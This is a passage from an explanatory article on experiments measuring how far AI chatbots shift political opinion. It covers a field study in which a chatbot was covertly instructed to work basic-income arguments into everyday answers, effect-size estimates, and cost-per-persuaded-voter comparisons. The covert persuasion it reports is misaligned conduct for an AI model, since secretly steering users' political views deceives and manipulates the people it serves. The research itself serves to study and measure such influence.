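effect of assignment = 0.60 × (effect on exposed people) + 0.40 × 0

so the effect on exposed people is 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 SD.

Comparing exposed people directly with unexposed people would be a mistake, because people who ask a chatbot about wages and automation may already differ from those who ask it for recipes. Dividing the effect of assignment by the difference in exposure rates between the groups keeps the comparison between whole randomly assigned groups.

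The division assumes that the instruction worked only through the mentions the researchers counted. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the chatbot also slanted its answers about unemployment without naming basic income. Velez and colleagues also used a stricter definition of exposure, counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued for its assigned side. Assignment raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD. This version also assumes that mentions had no effect when the chatbot didn't argue for its side.

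Either way, the effect on exposed people is less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation. Moving from 0.034 to 0.068 SD closes only about a tenth of the gap, so non-exposure can't be the main explanation.

### Why exposure did so little

The exposed people received little material about basic income. The sentences that named it added up to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Based on the totals, an exposed person had about 3.7 conversations that mentioned the topic, or roughly 200 words in all. That is close to the median for a single open conversation, but the words were spread over eight weeks, without a chance to raise an objection and get an answer.

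If having more persuasive conversations increases the effect, participants with more openings for persuasion should have shifted more. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the researchers found no sign of a larger effect in the top third. This is weak evidence, because an effect exactly proportional to the number of persuasive conversations would have been only about 0.03 SD larger in that group, which the data can't rule out.

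Fading probably contributed too, because the open effect was measured within minutes, while many covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect of assignment was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure, which is two fifths of the open effect. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Velez and colleagues chose it afterwards and it selects people by how they used the chatbot.

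Secrecy alone doesn't explain the result. The social media pilot was also covert, yet it moved people by 0.17 SD when they came to discuss the subject. The covert instruction for basic income was much more restrained. Some restraint may be unavoidable, because even when the chatbot limited its persuasion to one or two sentences at a time, users rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 SD each.

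Both groups heard about basic income, so the topic can't explain the gap, but it does limit how far the result generalizes. The researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views and which comes up naturally in conversations about money. On their platform, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and 0.04% were about abortion, so a covert campaign on abortion would have had far fewer chances to bring it up.

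Demand effects could have inflated the open chatbot's effect, because its goal was obvious. But the meta-analysis of studies that told participants the hypothesis found an average shift of 0.21 SD. Subtracting all of that from the open chatbot's 0.36 SD leaves 0.15 SD, still more than twice the effect on exposed people. The short, scattered exposure and the delay before the survey seem more likely to explain the difference, although the experiment didn't randomize either.

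### The cost of getting people to listen

An AI can change a voter's mind only if the voter first gets the message and then accepts it. Most experiments guarantee the first step and measure the second. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a price on both, using

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of people reached who change sides

The researchers assumed that a chatbot conversation would win over 5 in 100 people, which was the effect on support for in-state tuition five weeks after a conversation. To find out how much each conversation would cost, they ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also estimated the cost of conversations on Prolific.

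| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advert because of an assumption about the advert. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the median answer, an advert costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. Adverts would be more expensive than every chatbot method in the table only if they kept less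 than about 1.4% of their effect while the chatbot kept all of its effect.

Newer chatbots would improve these figures, since Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that they were more persuasive than campaign adverts. But people would still have to be willing to talk to them. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes, and recruiting every active American on Prolific would produce 5,500.

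### Too high or too low

Survey experiments may well overstate AI's influence on ordinary users. They pay people to listen, and the people who accept may be easier to persuade. When Velez and colleagues tested two models on Prolific, single conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, compared with 0.36 SD among voters they had recruited by email. Chen and colleagues noticed that Prolific users engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

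People outside a study may also be more suspicious. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short message calling ChatGPT politically biased made the chatbot less persuasive. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that researchers who require participants to engage with AI political outreach usually ignore whether people see it as legitimate. Outside a study, people who find it objectionable can close the window.

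Experiments with a single conversation may also underestimate how persuasive AI is in ordinary use. People may come to trust a chatbot that remembers them and that they use for years, whereas participants in the study by Velez and colleagues used theirs for only four weeks before the arguments began. The study also changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to persuade or could influence which sources it consults. Studies that record only opinions can also miss cases where an AI gets existing supporters to sign a petition, donate or vote.

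The field experiment is the better guide to what happens when a company quietly adds a few sentences to everyday answers. It is less informative about people who go to a chatbot for political advice. Such people are rare so far. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which found that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But these users start the conversation themselves and want an answer.
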